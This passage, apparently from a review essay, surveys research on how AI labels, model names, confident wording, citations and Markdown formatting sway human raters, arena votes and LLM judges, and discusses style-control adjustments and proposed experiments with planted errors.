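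The labels did change how much work people thought had gone into the story. Participants typically guessed that J. Taylor had spent about 148 minutes on it, and Claude about 6. Those who imagined more work tended to enjoy the story more, even among those who believed Claude had written it. An average can also hide effects that cancel out. Participants with a low opinion of AI were less willing to recommend the story under Claude's name than under J. Taylor's, while those with a high opinion of AI showed no such preference.

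Gallegos and colleagues (2026) studied political messages and stated their finding in their paper's title, *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*. In the British news experiment, too, the AI label left support for universal basic income unchanged, although it made readers think the article less accurate and lowered their interest in the policy. Readers can trust the source of an argument less and still find the argument convincing, so whether a study finds a label effect can depend on whether it measures perceived accuracy or support for the policy.

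*Visible Sources and Invisible Risks* (Lin and Zhang, 2026) found that an AI label on posts about science made true claims less believable and false claims more believable. This is the most worrying result for anyone who hopes that labels will make readers more careful. A label that lowered belief in everything would at least protect readers from false posts, but this one narrowed the gap between true and false claims, as the human label did for sound and fallacious comments. Perhaps readers take an AI label as a sign that a text is impersonal and objective, and that impression helps false claims more than true ones. The AI label did almost no harm in the fallacy experiment, but this result shows that we can't expect the same in general.

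### Naming the model

All of these labels distinguish people from AI. Someone choosing between AI products instead sees the names of models. When both answers in a comparison come from AI, a general penalty for AI would cancel out, but a preference for one model's name would not.

Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026), in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, gave 162 people a model to work with and a description that might not match it. They used three OpenAI models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-5) and three from Anthropic's Claude family, each set ranging from weak to strong. Before starting, every participant read a page with a model's name, release year and scores for reasoning, speed and creativity, next to those of the other models in its family. The researchers paired each real model with each description in the same family, making 18 combinations with nine people in each. The model was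 weaker than its description for 54 people, stronger for 54 and accurately described for 54. Everyone had to pass a short quiz on the page, so they had noticed the label.

They then used the model to try to reproduce a picture, write a message to an employer, and invent funny phrases to fit sets of initials. Before and after these tasks, they rated how useful and easy to use the model was on a five-point scale, and how intelligent it seemed on a seven-point scale.

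The descriptions affected participants' expectations before they used the model. Those who read the inflated description expected to rate the model 4.21 for usefulness and 5.46 for intelligence, compared with 3.96 and 4.79 among those whose description undersold it. After the tasks, the first group lowered its ratings and the second raised them. Morabito and colleagues conclude that using the model narrowed the gap but did not close it.

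However, the paper does not report a direct test of the gap that remained after use. It reports significance tests for the ratings before use and an analysis of how much each person's ratings changed. The analysis of change is good evidence that the groups moved towards each other, but it can't establish that a reliable difference remained, which would take a comparison of the ratings after use. This matters because the study's main claim is that first impressions survive experience.

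The design also complicates the comparison because the two groups had different mixes of models. The strongest model in a family cannot have an inflated description, so two-thirds of the people given one were using the weakest model. Similarly, two-thirds of those with an undersold model were using the strongest. Some of the narrowing could therefore come from people noticing how good their model was. Any remaining gap would be more striking, since the people with the worse models would still be giving the higher ratings.

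GPT-5 scored the quality of every submission, and each step up in the real model's strength raised the score by 0.44 standard deviations. The description had no detectable effect (0.14, p = 0.28), though the rough scoring may have missed a small one. Human raters who checked a sample agreed only weakly with one another about which submissions were better, and GPT-5 agreed with them about as weakly. Still, the scores picked up the difference between real models, so a large effect of the description would probably have shown up too.

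People's changes of opinion were almost unrelated to the quality of their work and much more closely related to whether the model had met their expectations. The standardised coefficient was about 0.5 for expectations, compared with 0.1 or less for quality. The paper's title is based on this result, but I think it goes too far. A rough measure of quality will correlate weakly with anything, even if users do respond to quality. The question about expectations also comes close to asking for the change of opinion itself, because someone who expected a poor model and got a decent one will say that it beat their expectations and rate it higher than before.

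People may edit a model's output less when they believe the model is strong. In the task with the initials, people whose model came with an inflated description submitted phrases roughly twice as similar to the model's own wording as those from people whose model was undersold. But this task always came last, and the two groups mostly used different models, so the description is only one possible cause.

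Participants in this experiment rated a model after a whole session, whereas raters in a preference comparison judge particular answers. The results therefore apply most directly to satisfaction surveys and to companies that ask staff whether a new assistant is better than the old one. They apply less to an arena, where voters see the names only after voting. They also provide little evidence about names that people have learned from experience to trust, since the description was false for two-thirds of the participants and nobody had time to build up a record of the model's mistakes.

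### Labels and LLM judges

Nahar and colleagues gave their comments and labels to three models that have since been superseded, GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and found no reliable difference between any two labels. GPT-5.2, for example, rated fallacious comments 0.80 points below sound ones without a label and 0.67 points below with the human label. Among people, the human label reduced that gap from 1.47 points to 0.42. The models' results held when the researchers asked them to reason step by step or to act as experts in logic.

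People who saw no label separated sound from fallacious comments by more points than any of the three models did, so stable ratings don't necessarily reflect good judgement. The models did better than people only when a label had misled the people.

Haverals and Martin found the reverse when they gave their literary comparisons to 13 language models. The models chose the GPT-4 passage 49.4% of the time without labels, 29.8% with correct labels and 64.1% with reversed ones. The 34.3-point difference between correct and reversed labels is two and a half times as large as the difference for people. On the Bradley-Terry scale, the effect of the human label was about 0.72 for the models and 0.28 for people. All 13 models were more biased than the human participants were on average. Results were similar with neutral labels and with a label that credited the text to "an award-winning AI", so Queneau's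 fame can't be the main cause of the models' bias.

One of the 30 styles was the lipogram, a text that avoids a chosen letter, here *e*. Queneau's translator kept to the rule, but GPT-4's version broke it nine times. The language models chose GPT-4's version in 29% of trials when it was correctly labeled and in 64% when it was labeled as human-written. GPT-4o mini justified this choice by praising the passage for leaving out the letter. People chose GPT-4's version less often when it was labeled as human-written, in 18% of trials compared with 39%. Each of these groups had only about 30 people, so the drop may be chance, but there is no sign that a human label led people to excuse a broken rule they could check by looking.

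In a second study with 14 models, Haverals and Martin compared the reasons each model gave for its choices under correct and reversed labels. The models switched to the other passage in about a third of 5,846 pairs, and their reasons usually changed too. Claude Sonnet 4, for instance, praised Queneau's invented science-fiction vocabulary under correct labels and criticised the same words as excessive under reversed labels. When a model discussed under both sets of labels whether a text followed the rules of its style, its argument switched to favour the other passage in 30% of cases, compared with only 9% for arguments about clarity. A developer who reads such explanations to check an LLM judge could easily miss the label's influence, because each explanation sounds reasonable by itself.

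The two studies differ in too many ways to say which is typical. In the fallacy task, a model saw one comment at a time and a statement about who had written all of them. In the literary task, it had to choose between two passages with opposite labels. Without labels, that choice was close to a coin toss, and a label can have the most influence when nothing else settles the question. The studies also used different models, including some much older ones in the literary study. Giving the same models the fallacious comments in pairs, with opposite labels, would show how much of the conflict between the results comes from the format.

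### Why the results conflict

Much of the disagreement among studies of people comes from which labels they compared. In the fallacy experiment, the AI label lowered the rating of a bad comment by 0.82 points relative to the human label, but raised it by a negligible 0.13 relative to no label, so the large AI penalty appears only in the comparison with a human label. The literary experiment and the second experiment on relationship advice also compared AI with human labels, so a penalty there may actually be a bonus for human authorship. The British news experiment compared an AI label with no label and still found a small drop, so the choice of comparison can't explain all of the disagreement.

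AI labels seem to lower ratings most when people are judging something they associate with having a human life, such as a literary voice or shared feeling. The judge's personal involvement may also matter. Festor and colleagues contrast their results with an experiment by Rubin and colleagues (2025), in which people described an emotional experience of their own and received a reply. Those participants felt less empathy in the reply when they believed it came from an AI. The people who rated relationship advice read messages meant for somebody else, which is closer to a paid rater's position.

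The quality of the texts may be just as important. In the fallacy experiment, labels made a large difference for bad comments and none for sound ones. The relationship advice and the short stories were competently written, with no particular mistakes for a careful reader to catch. If a label mainly changes how hard people look for mistakes, an experiment that uses texts without mistakes will tend to find no effect, and researchers may conclude that labels are harmless.

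Finally, people can't respond to a label they haven't noticed. The relationship experiments suggest this most clearly, since a penalty appeared once the label was on every page. Recall of the label was also imperfect in other studies, at about 86% for the short stories and 82% for the news comments. But the news comments produced the largest label effect, so missed labels can explain some of the null results but not the whole disagreement between studies.

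### A test with known errors

None of these experiments had professional reviewers check AI output with known errors, which is the situation that matters most for oversight. To test this with programmers, researchers could take a set of AI-written code changes, plant a bug in half of them, and run tests to confirm that the other half worked. They would tell each programmer, at random, that a colleague, an unnamed AI system, a weak model or a strong model had written the change, then ask the programmer to approve or reject it.

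The researchers would need to count both the bugs that reviewers caught and the working changes that they wrongly rejected. A label that only made reviewers harsher would increase both, while one that made them more careful would lead to more bugs caught without more wrong rejections. The experiment would need about 390 reviews of faulty changes under each label to have a good chance of detecting a fall from 60% to 50% in the share of bugs caught. In practice it would need more, because reviews by the same person tend to be similar.

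Random labels would still be unfair to reviewers who have good reason to trust a particular model. So a second part of the experiment should recruit reviewers who have worked with the models for months and show the models' true names to only some of them. If the names helped, the reviewers who saw them would catch more bugs in the same time, perhaps by spending longer on the weaker model's changes. If they caught fewer, even accurate names would be making them worse at reviewing.

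## Do confident wording and citations hide errors?

A confident tone or citations are more directly relevant to whether an answer is right than a label saying where the answer came from. Either cue does harm if judges check less carefully when they see it and miss mistakes they would have caught in a plainer answer.

### Assertive answers and missed mistakes

Hosking and colleagues measured this in their experiment with hidden instructions about tone. Five language models wrote product descriptions, news summaries and answers to how-to questions. One group of crowdworkers, instructed to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google, marked several types of error. Other groups rated the outputs' overall quality and assertiveness. The table compares the share of outputs in which crowdworkers found a factual error with the share in which the researchers found one, in a sample they checked themselves.

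| Instruction about tone | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The researchers found the most factual errors in the assertive answers, but the crowdworkers found the fewest there. Crowdworkers reported errors at more than half the researchers' rate in cautious answers, but at less than a tenth of that rate in assertive ones. The pattern was similar for answers that misrepresented the user's own material, such as a summary that changed a detail of the article.

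The way the error-markers were paid may explain part of this. They earned 60 pence for each pair of answers, and their median pay was over £13 an hour, so a typical worker spent less than three minutes on a pair. That is barely enough time to read two answers and tick the boxes, let alone look anything up.

The researchers' column is the less reliable half of the table because they were testing their own hypothesis and couldn't avoid noticing each answer's tone. They also sampled only about 60 answers for each instruction, so the difference between 24.6% and 12.5% is roughly 14 faulty answers versus 6.

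The cautious answers also tended to be shorter, with fewer statements that could be wrong. Almost a quarter of them were refusals, which Hosking and colleagues left out of this comparison. The mistakes in the longer, assertive answers may have been harder to find. But the crowdworkers marked fewer errors in total in the assertive answers, even though those answers apparently contained more. Difficulty alone could explain that only if the mistakes in the assertive answers were far harder to spot.

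Ratings of assertiveness and overall quality had a correlation of 0.68, where 1 would mean that they always rose and fell together in exact proportion. Different people gave the two ratings, so one rater's impression could not have influenced both. However, the assertiveness raters were asked how "assertive and persuasive" the answer was, so the correlation probably overstates how much people like a confident tone for its own sake.

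In a separate set of 900 answers, Hosking and colleagues estimated how much each type of error lowered the overall rating. Refusing a reasonable request lowered it the most, while factual errors had a much smaller effect. This may not mean that raters cared little about accuracy, because the estimate relied on errors that crowdworkers had marked, and crowdworkers seem to miss most factual errors. If a rater gave an answer a low rating because of a mistake the markers had missed, the analysis would treat that answer as accurate and underestimate the effect of factual errors.

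In another test, crowdworkers judged answers that a model had written to a different request. A question about how to make sloe gin, for example, might be paired with a product description. Such an answer is irrelevant but no less true, and the crowdworkers had instructions to judge the facts regardless of the request. They still marked these answers more often as factually wrong and as self-contradictory. They did not mark them more often as repetitive, so they weren't just marking every kind of error.

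This is the reverse of the halo effect in the Nobel experiment, because a bad overall impression made the facts look worse. (Some crowdworkers may also have taken "factually incorrect" to mean "the wrong answer to this question".) If people judge facts partly by their impression of the whole answer, an assertive tone can hide mistakes by improving that impression, even if nobody consciously treats the tone as evidence.

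### When stated uncertainty helps

A hedge helps a judge find mistakes if the model hedges more often when it is wrong. Suppose that 40 of a model's 100 answers are wrong, and that a judge has time to check 40 answers properly. If the judge picks them at random, they will find 16 of the mistakes on average. If the model hedges on 30 of the wrong answers and 10 of the right ones, the judge can check the hedged answers and find 30. But if the model hedges on 40% of the wrong answers and 40% of the right ones, checking the hedged answers will find only 16 mistakes, no better than picking at random.

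The hedge also has to apply to the claim that might be wrong. In the circuit-breaker answer, "the circuit is probably overloaded" casts doubt on the part that is right. "This is safe only if your wiring can carry 20 amps" would lead the homeowner to check the dangerous part.

Models don't seem to reliably hedge more when they are less certain. Ghafouri, Mohammadzadeh and colleagues (2024), in *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models*, had GPT-4 judge whether political statements were true, explain each verdict and score its own uncertainty. They asked 467 American adults to rate how assertive the explanations sounded. The correlation between these ratings and the model's certainty was only 0.15.

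The correlation was weak partly because the researchers had also produced a more assertive and a less assertive version of every explanation. For the original versions alone, the correlation was 0.19, still too weak to rule out chance. A reader who relied on the tone would have learned very little about how certain the model was. Ghafouri and colleagues did not test whether the tone changed what people believed.

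The problem seems to persist in newer reasoning models, which write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (Gani, Meskin and colleagues, 2026) scored how decisive the wording of that reasoning was, from 0 to 1. A small DeepSeek model answered 76% of a set of legal questions correctly, with an average decisiveness of 0.67. On a set of very hard expert questions, it answered only 6% correctly, with an average decisiveness of 0.68. A larger model, QwQ-32B, did somewhat better, but its decisiveness fell only from 0.62 to 0.55 between the same two sets, while its accuracy fell from 82% to 11%. Both models are far weaker than today's best, so the exact figures may not carry over.

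Hedged wording can be as uninformative as confident wording. Gani and colleagues compared an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with a version that other researchers had trained further on examples of long reasoning. On graduate-level questions, the further-trained version's wording was less decisive (0.46, compared with 0.80 for the original), but two measures of its internal confidence were slightly higher. The training had added phrases of self-doubt without making the model less certain. A judge who reads those phrases as warnings will spend time checking answers that are no more likely to be wrong than the others.

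Crowdworkers seem to read hedges as warnings. In Hosking and colleagues' experiment, they marked the most factual errors in the cautious answers, which also received the lowest quality ratings. A model that hedges honestly may therefore lose comparisons to one that never hedges, and a developer who trains on those comparisons would reward the wrong model.

### Citations that few people check

Unlike confident wording, a citation gives a judge a source to check. In *Search Engines in an AI Era*, Venkit, Laban and colleagues (2024) watched 21 people with research training use chatbots that search the web and cite what they find. The participants asked questions in their own fields, talked through their reactions, and had plenty of time to follow the links. All 21 reported citations that did not support the sentences they were attached to. Sometimes the sentence was true but the chatbot had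 cited the wrong source.

Those were unusually favourable conditions for checking. One participant described a more ordinary habit: "I'll just see that there is a source. That's it."

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, measured how much people trust answers with citations that they mostly don't check. They recruited 303 people online and had each of them ask a chatbot ten questions of their own. The same model wrote every answer, and each was cut to three sentences. Depending on the group, answers had zero, one or five citations, shown as small bracketed numbers. Some participants got links to pages that a web search had found for the answer, while others got links from earlier participants' questions. The researchers added the citations after the model had written the answer, so an answer with five citations was no more likely to be correct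 than one with none.

Participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. The average was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. Most of the increase came with the first citation, and chance could easily explain the difference between one citation and five.

Ding and colleagues report that trust rose even when the citations were random, but the evidence for this is fairly weak. In their analysis, relevant citations raised trust by 0.39 points over no citations. Random citations raised it by 0.27 points less, a gain of about 0.13. They do not report a test of that gain across all answers, and it is small compared with the margin of error on the 0.39 and 0.27 figures. They also treat about 3,000 ratings as independent, although each person gave ten of them.

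The penalty for random citations is puzzling because most participants who saw them would not have known they were random. Participants could see where a citation led only by moving the mouse over its number to reveal a web address, and they did this for fewer than 10% of the answers that had citations. Some of the gap may come from differences between the two groups, which had only 87 and 110 members, since one may have been less trusting to begin with. If so, random citations could increase trust almost as much as relevant ones among readers who never check them.

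In an experiment by Ding and colleagues, people who checked a citation trusted the answer less. They interpret this as doubt leading people to check, but a disappointing link could also have lowered trust. Nobody was randomly assigned to check, so the data can't separate the two explanations. The recorded checks were also only glances at a web address, which can reveal that a link is off-topic but not whether the page supports the claim. Nobody assessed the answers for accuracy, so the experiment shows that citations raise trust but not that they make people miss mistakes.

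### Public voters and researchers

Arena votes provide a larger body of evidence. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected about 12,000 votes on pairs of answers from models with web search. For roughly 800 conversations, they used a language model to read the cited pages and decide whether each one supported, contradicted or was irrelevant to the claim citing it. They then added the number of citations of each kind to the Bradley-Terry model.

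*SciArena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar analysis for a site that answers questions about scientific literature. The site's first phase relied on 102 researchers, each with at least two peer-reviewed publications and an hour of training in the task. The coefficients below show how each feature was associated with winning votes.

| Feature of the answer | Search Arena | SciArena |
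|---|---|---|
| Number of citations | 0.21 | 0.04 |
| Supporting citations | 0.29 | 0.16 |
| Irrelevant citations | 0.27 | −0.15 (irrelevant and contradicting together) |
| Contradicting citations | No reliable effect | Included above |

In Search Arena, the formula predicts that an answer one standard deviation ahead in supporting citations wins 57% of the votes against an otherwise equal answer. An equal lead in irrelevant citations also gives about 57%. In SciArena, the predicted share is 54% for a lead in supporting citations and 46% for a lead in bad ones. The researchers voting in SciArena had mild preferences, but they distinguished good citations from bad ones, unlike the public voting in Search Arena.

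These results don't establish that voters only counted citations. Many of the irrelevant citations led to pages on a related topic, or to pages from which the model had drawn a slightly overstated inference. Answers with many such citations may also have contained more detail, which voters may have liked, since they generally preferred longer answers. Search Arena's voters also responded to the type of source. Answers that cited Wikipedia did a little worse, perhaps because an encyclopedia is a poor source for this week's sports results. With only 800 labelled conversations, the analysis could also have missed a moderate difference between supporting and irrelevant citations.

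Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, returned to the SciArena votes and separated the number of citations from their variety. They measured variety by entropy,

D = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of an answer's citations that go to source i. Four citations to four different papers give a D of 2, and four citations to the same paper give 0. An increase of one standard deviation in variety raised an answer's chance of winning by 1.8 percentage points, while the same increase in the number of citations lowered it by 3.5 points.

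Zhao and colleagues found a small positive effect of citation count, but Hou and colleagues measure something different because they compare answers with the same variety of citations. Eight citations split evenly among four papers have a D of 2, just like four citations to four papers. The additional citations in their comparison are therefore largely repeats, and the researchers judging the answers apparently disliked repetition more than they disliked references.

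Hou and colleagues found the same pattern in 169 comparisons from another project, ResearchQA, in which 31 annotators with doctoral-level training judged answers to scientific questions. The effects were much larger, at 11.7 points for variety and −6.5 for number. The annotators also penalised answers whose in-text citation numbers did not match the reference list, by 10.1 points for each standard deviation of mismatch.

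However, all 169 comparisons were between the same two models. If the judges preferred one of them for other reasons, its citation habits would have seemed to win votes even if they had no effect. Readers can also notice that a cited reference is missing from the list without opening any sources, so the penalty for mismatches is not evidence that experts verify claims.

LLM judges reacted strongly to how references look. Hou and colleagues kept the text of an answer the same and changed only its reference list. Changing the publication years or scrambling the words in the titles made four LLM judges 6 to 20 percentage points less likely to prefer the answer. Shuffling the web addresses, so that titles had the wrong links, reduced the preference by only 2 to 4 points. A person who clicked on the links would probably have found the shuffled addresses the most serious problem, but the LLM judges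 had no access to the sources.

### Why the researchers chose differently

The obvious explanation for the difference between the two arenas is how well users know the sources. A researcher asking about their own field may recognise a cited paper and know, without opening it, that it doesn't support the claim. Someone who has never heard of the paper would have to open it to tell whether the citation is relevant.

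Judges' access to the cited papers also matters. The judges in both research datasets could open the papers, whereas participants in the experiment by Ding and colleagues saw only a web address. But access helps only if judges use it, and Hou and colleagues warn that even experts can judge citations lazily.

The task may be just as important. Someone who asks for the current state of research on a topic wants to know what particular papers found, so a misattributed finding is an error in the content. Only about a fifth of the requests in Search Arena were simple factual questions, and many of the rest asked for advice, analysis or creative writing. An irrelevant link does little damage to a good holiday suggestion.

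SciArena also had the models write in plain text and gave both models in a pair the same 30 extracts from the scientific literature. This reduced differences in layout and in the quality of the available sources, so differences in attribution may have been easier to notice.

All of these conditions changed together between the two sites, so we can't tell from the votes which mattered most. If the main factor was access to the sources, a developer could improve ratings by showing the relevant passage beside each claim, but if it was the raters' knowledge, the developer would have to hire different raters.

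### Planting the errors

An experiment could separate these explanations by planting mistakes in half of a set of verified answers, as in the proposed test with programmers. To vary confidence without changing the content, the researchers would add an opening sentence expressing certainty, doubt about the answer in general, or doubt about the specific claim that might be wrong. Some judges would see no opening sentence.

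The answers would also have either no citations, irrelevant citations or relevant ones. In a faulty answer, a relevant citation would link to a page that exposes the mistake, such as a wiring guide in the case of the larger circuit breaker. Experts and non-experts would judge the same answers, and the links would work for only half of each group, to separate the effect of having access to the sources from the effect of knowing the subject.

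Suppose that non-experts caught 60% of the mistakes without a confident opening and 50% with one, while experts caught the same share either way. The confident opening would then hide errors only from people who lacked the knowledge to find them. If experts with working links also caught fewer mistakes when the opening was confident, that would be strong evidence for the substitution view.

The researchers could also tell some judges that the opening sentences had been assigned at random. Judges who rely on confidence because it is usually informative should then ignore it. If a confident opening still led them to miss mistakes, their reliance on it would be hard to defend as a sensible use of evidence.

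This study would need about 780 judgements of faulty answers in each of four groups to show that a ten-point drop occurs among non-experts but not experts. That is four times as many judgements in total as it would take to show the drop in one kind of judge.

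## Formatting and length: distortion or part of quality?

Bolding an answer's key words may help a reader find them, but it doesn't make the answer more accurate. Extra length can be padding, or it can be useful explanation, such as why a 20-amp breaker is dangerous on thin wire. Arena operators have to decide whether their rankings should fully count votes for longer or more heavily formatted answers.

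### How style control works

Yann Dubois and colleagues (2024) used an early version of the method in length-controlled AlpacaEval, which corrects an LLM judge's comparisons for the length of the answers. In *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang (2024) applied the same idea to human votes. They measured length in tokens, which are words and word fragments, and counted headings, bold phrases and lists. Chatbots produce these with Markdown, typed symbols that the website turns into formatting.

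The adjustment has five steps:

1. Count each feature in both answers.
2. Take the difference between the answers and divide it by its standard deviation across all votes, so that one unit is a typical gap in that feature.
3. Add these differences to the Bradley-Terry formula, each with its own coefficient.
4. Find the model scores and coefficients that together make the recorded votes most probable.
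5. Rank the models by their scores alone.

The formula becomes

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b + γ₁Δ₁ + γ₂Δ₂ + …)))

where Δ₁ is the standardised difference in one feature, such as bold text, and γ₁ is the advantage that one unit of it adds.

Suppose model A wins 60% of its votes against model B, a score advantage of 0.41, and A's answers usually contain two more units of bold text than B's. If the coefficient for bold is 0.10 per unit, bold accounts for 0.20 of the advantage. With the remaining 0.21, A would be expected to win about 55% of the votes if both models used the same amount of bold.

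The coefficient comes mainly from differences between votes on the same pair of models. If A beats B more often on prompts where A's lead over B in the use of bold text is larger than usual, the coefficient will be positive. Style control then uses this coefficient to explain the average gap between the two models.

The analyst also has to choose how to measure a difference. Li and colleagues divide the gap in length by the combined length of both answers, because 20 extra tokens double a 20-token answer but hardly change a 500-token one. Other arenas use the raw gap, so their coefficients are not directly comparable with those of Li and colleagues.

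When Li and colleagues applied the adjustment, two small models, GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini, fell below most of the leading models of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose. Length had by far the largest effect of the four features. In LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*, which covers votes from 2025, the style coefficients stayed fairly stable.

Arena now publishes its text, vision, search and document rankings both with and without style control. It has also extended style control to cover emoji and the sentiment of an answer. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, it made unadjusted scores the default for the search ranking in August 2025, because style affected votes on search answers differently from votes in ordinary chat.

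In May 2026, Arena began counting comparisons that interrupt an ordinary chat. It found that the answer on the left had an advantage in them, so it added a term to the formula to remove that advantage. Correcting for length and bold text is more controversial because, unlike position, they might make an answer better.

### What 127,092 French votes show

Zilinskas and colleagues measured these effects in much more detail on Compar:IA, an arena run by the French government. They left out ties and reconstructed the text each voter could see when voting. Their full analysis covers 127,092 votes on 116 models and includes formatting, length, readability, sentence structure and vocabulary variety. To measure variety, they slid a 50-word window through each answer and calculated the share of distinct words in it.

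The results are changes in odds. Two equal models have odds of 1 to 1, so each wins 50% of the votes. If one model's odds rise by 11.0%, to 1.11 to 1, it wins 52.6%. The table shows how the odds change when an answer is one standard deviation ahead in a feature. The last column converts the results of the full analysis into a share of votes between otherwise equal models.

| Feature | Odds, feature alone | Odds, with other formatting | Odds, full analysis | Share of votes |
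|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text | +27.0% | +19.0% | +11.0% | 52.6% |
| Headings | +22.3% | +9.1% | +6.8% | 51.6% |
| Lists | +16.8% | +6.6% | +1.7% (not reliable) | 50.4% |
| Emoji | +8.8% | +3.5% | +3.3% | 50.8% |
| Code blocks | +4.8% | +0.8% (not reliable) | +2.4% | 50.6% |
| Length | – | – | +8.3% | 52.0% |
| Vocabulary variety | – | – | +16.8% | 53.9% |

The formatting figures shrink from left to right because long answers tend to have more headings, lists and bold text. An analysis of one feature alone therefore includes the effects of the others that usually come with it. The separate figures for lists and headings mean little as a result, although the one for bold held up fairly well. (The first two columns use a slightly larger set of votes, but on the smaller set the figure for bold still falls, from 20.4% to 11.0%.)

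Each effect is small, but they add up. If two models were otherwise equal, an answer one standard deviation above its rival in bold text, headings and length would win about 56% of the votes.

Vocabulary variety has the largest figure, but it is hardly a presentation cue. A voter can see bold text at a glance but has to read an answer to notice varied wording. Variety may also reflect content, since an answer that names wire gauges, insulation and heat will use more different words than one that keeps repeating "breaker". The full adjustment removes the effects of both vocabulary variety and bold text from the ranking, including any part of them that reflects content.

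Under the full adjustment, 36 of the 116 models moved by at least ten places. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which formats heavily, fell 48 places, while the more concise GPT-5.3 rose 43. On Compar:IA's public site on 27 July 2026, GPT-5.3 ranked first with style control, which is the default, and 47th without it. Mistral Medium 2508 ranked 28th with style control and second without it. Small effects can move models this far if many models have similar scores, which is likely with more than a hundred models.

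If the adjustment mainly removed bias, the adjusted ranking should agree better with tests of ability that don't depend on votes. Zilinskas and colleagues checked this against seven benchmarks and found no improvement. The broadest benchmark, the Epoch Capabilities Index, combines results from many tests and covered 38 of the models. Its rank correlation with the arena was 0.72 before adjustment, 0.70 after adjusting for formatting, and 0.64 after the full adjustment. Adjusting for formatting lowered the correlation with all seven benchmarks, and the full adjustment lowered it with six, though chance could explain each of these drops.

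This is some evidence, though not strong, that formatting doesn't badly distort the raw ranking. The Epoch index comparison did not include GPT-5.3 or Mistral Medium, two of the models that moved furthest. The developers with the best models may also format most heavily, in which case the raw ranking would track ability well even if bold text were no guide to which of two answers was right. A model's average use of formatting did correlate with its raw rating, at 0.60, although that rating comes from the same votes.

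A benchmark that checks only final answers gives no credit for a clear explanation. Adjusting ratings for formatting and length could therefore remove something readers value without changing how well the ratings correlate with the benchmark.

### Why votes cannot separate the explanations

Some of the French results suggest that voters reward formatting where it is useful. Code blocks raised the odds of winning by 13.1% on coding requests but lowered them by 6.1% on writing requests. If formatting merely impressed voters, code blocks should have helped on writing requests too. Bold text was associated with winning in eight of nine types of task. The exception was translation, where there is usually little reason to emphasise words. However, Zilinskas and colleagues sorted the requests with simple, unvalidated keyword rules, and a third fitted no type.

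Extra length also mattered much more among short answers. Being one standard deviation longer raised the odds by 44.6% when answers were shorter than the median and by 6.3% when they were longer. This would fit with short answers often leaving out something important. But someone judging by length alone would also notice a doubling in length more easily when the answers are short.

The results for longer conversations fit the idea that voters use bold text as a shortcut. A lead in bold text raised the odds of winning by 15.8% when people voted after a single exchange, but by 3.1% when they voted after several. The effect of vocabulary variety fell only slightly, from 16.2% to 13.7%. Perhaps voters who had seen more of a model's work had less need to go by appearance, as the conditional view predicts. But users chose whether to continue, so the people and questions in longer conversations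 may have been different. Bold text may also be more useful to someone seeing a model's work for the first time.

In another arena, described in Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025), the left-hand answer won only 20% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens shorter than its rival, and 67% when it was 2,000 tokens longer. Scale AI also found that answers that took longer to load did better, even though waiting doesn't make an answer better. Users may have taken the delay as a sign of careful thought, as Scale AI suggests, or the slower answers may have been better in ways the regression didn't measure. Either explanation could also apply to length, so a positive coefficient for length can be misleading.

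More votes would not show whether voters reward length itself or the completeness that may come with it. Suppose voters simply like long answers, and each standard deviation of length adds 0.08 to an answer's log-odds of winning, which matches the 8.3% increase in odds on Compar:IA. Now suppose instead that voters want completeness rather than length, and each standard deviation of completeness adds 0.16. If an answer that is one standard deviation longer is on average half a standard deviation more complete, the regression will still give length a coefficient of about 0.16 × 0.5 = 0.08. Nobody has measured completeness, so the regression results would be the same in both cases, and more votes would only make the 0.08 estimate more precise.

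Style control lowers a model's score by the same amount whether the extra length is useful or padding. If a model's answers are one standard deviation longer than average because it warns people about thin wire when they ask about breakers, its score falls by 0.08, or about 14 points on the chess-style scale. The model loses credit for the warning, which is what the homeowner most needed. Li and colleagues give a similar example, in which a model works through a reasoning problem step by step and its answer becomes both longer and better.

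The adjustment can also be too weak. Style control uses one coefficient for all extra words, so the coefficient reflects a mixture of useful detail and padding. If voters reward padding more than useful detail, a model that pads its answers will keep part of its unearned advantage. In the opposite case, style control will subtract too much from the scores of models that add useful detail.

Even someone who thinks that layout is part of quality still has a good reason to adjust for formatting, because it is easy to change. Scale AI noticed that two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, often returned text without Markdown and tended to rank lower. Scale AI had chosen not to ask them for formatting, but a user could do so in one sentence. Someone choosing a model may therefore want to know how the models would compare if they all formatted their answers the same way.

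This argument is much weaker for length. Asking for a longer answer will not produce a warning about thin wire if the model has not learned that wire thickness matters. An arena could reasonably adjust for formatting but not for length, or publish the raw and adjusted rankings side by side, as Zilinskas and colleagues advise.

### The same content in Markdown and in prose

Fixed-content experiments avoid this problem with unmeasured quality. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) had a model write the same answers in both Markdown and plain prose. Soumik and a volunteer each compared 30 pairs and chose the version they would rather read and use. They chose Markdown 57% of the time.

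Five LLM judges, all since superseded, compared the same pairs. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose Markdown 97% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Flash 90%, Claude Sonnet 4 83% and Llama 3.3 70B 73%. GPT-4o chose it 53% of the time, close to the rate for the two people.

The human figure is very uncertain. It rests on 60 verdicts and has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points either way, so it is consistent with no preference or a fairly strong one. The two people made the same choice on only 53% of the pairs, little more than expected by chance. One of them also ran the study, though a version's position didn't reveal whether it was in Markdown. The three most extreme LLM judges clearly liked Markdown more than these two readers did, but the comparison can't establish how people in general feel about it.

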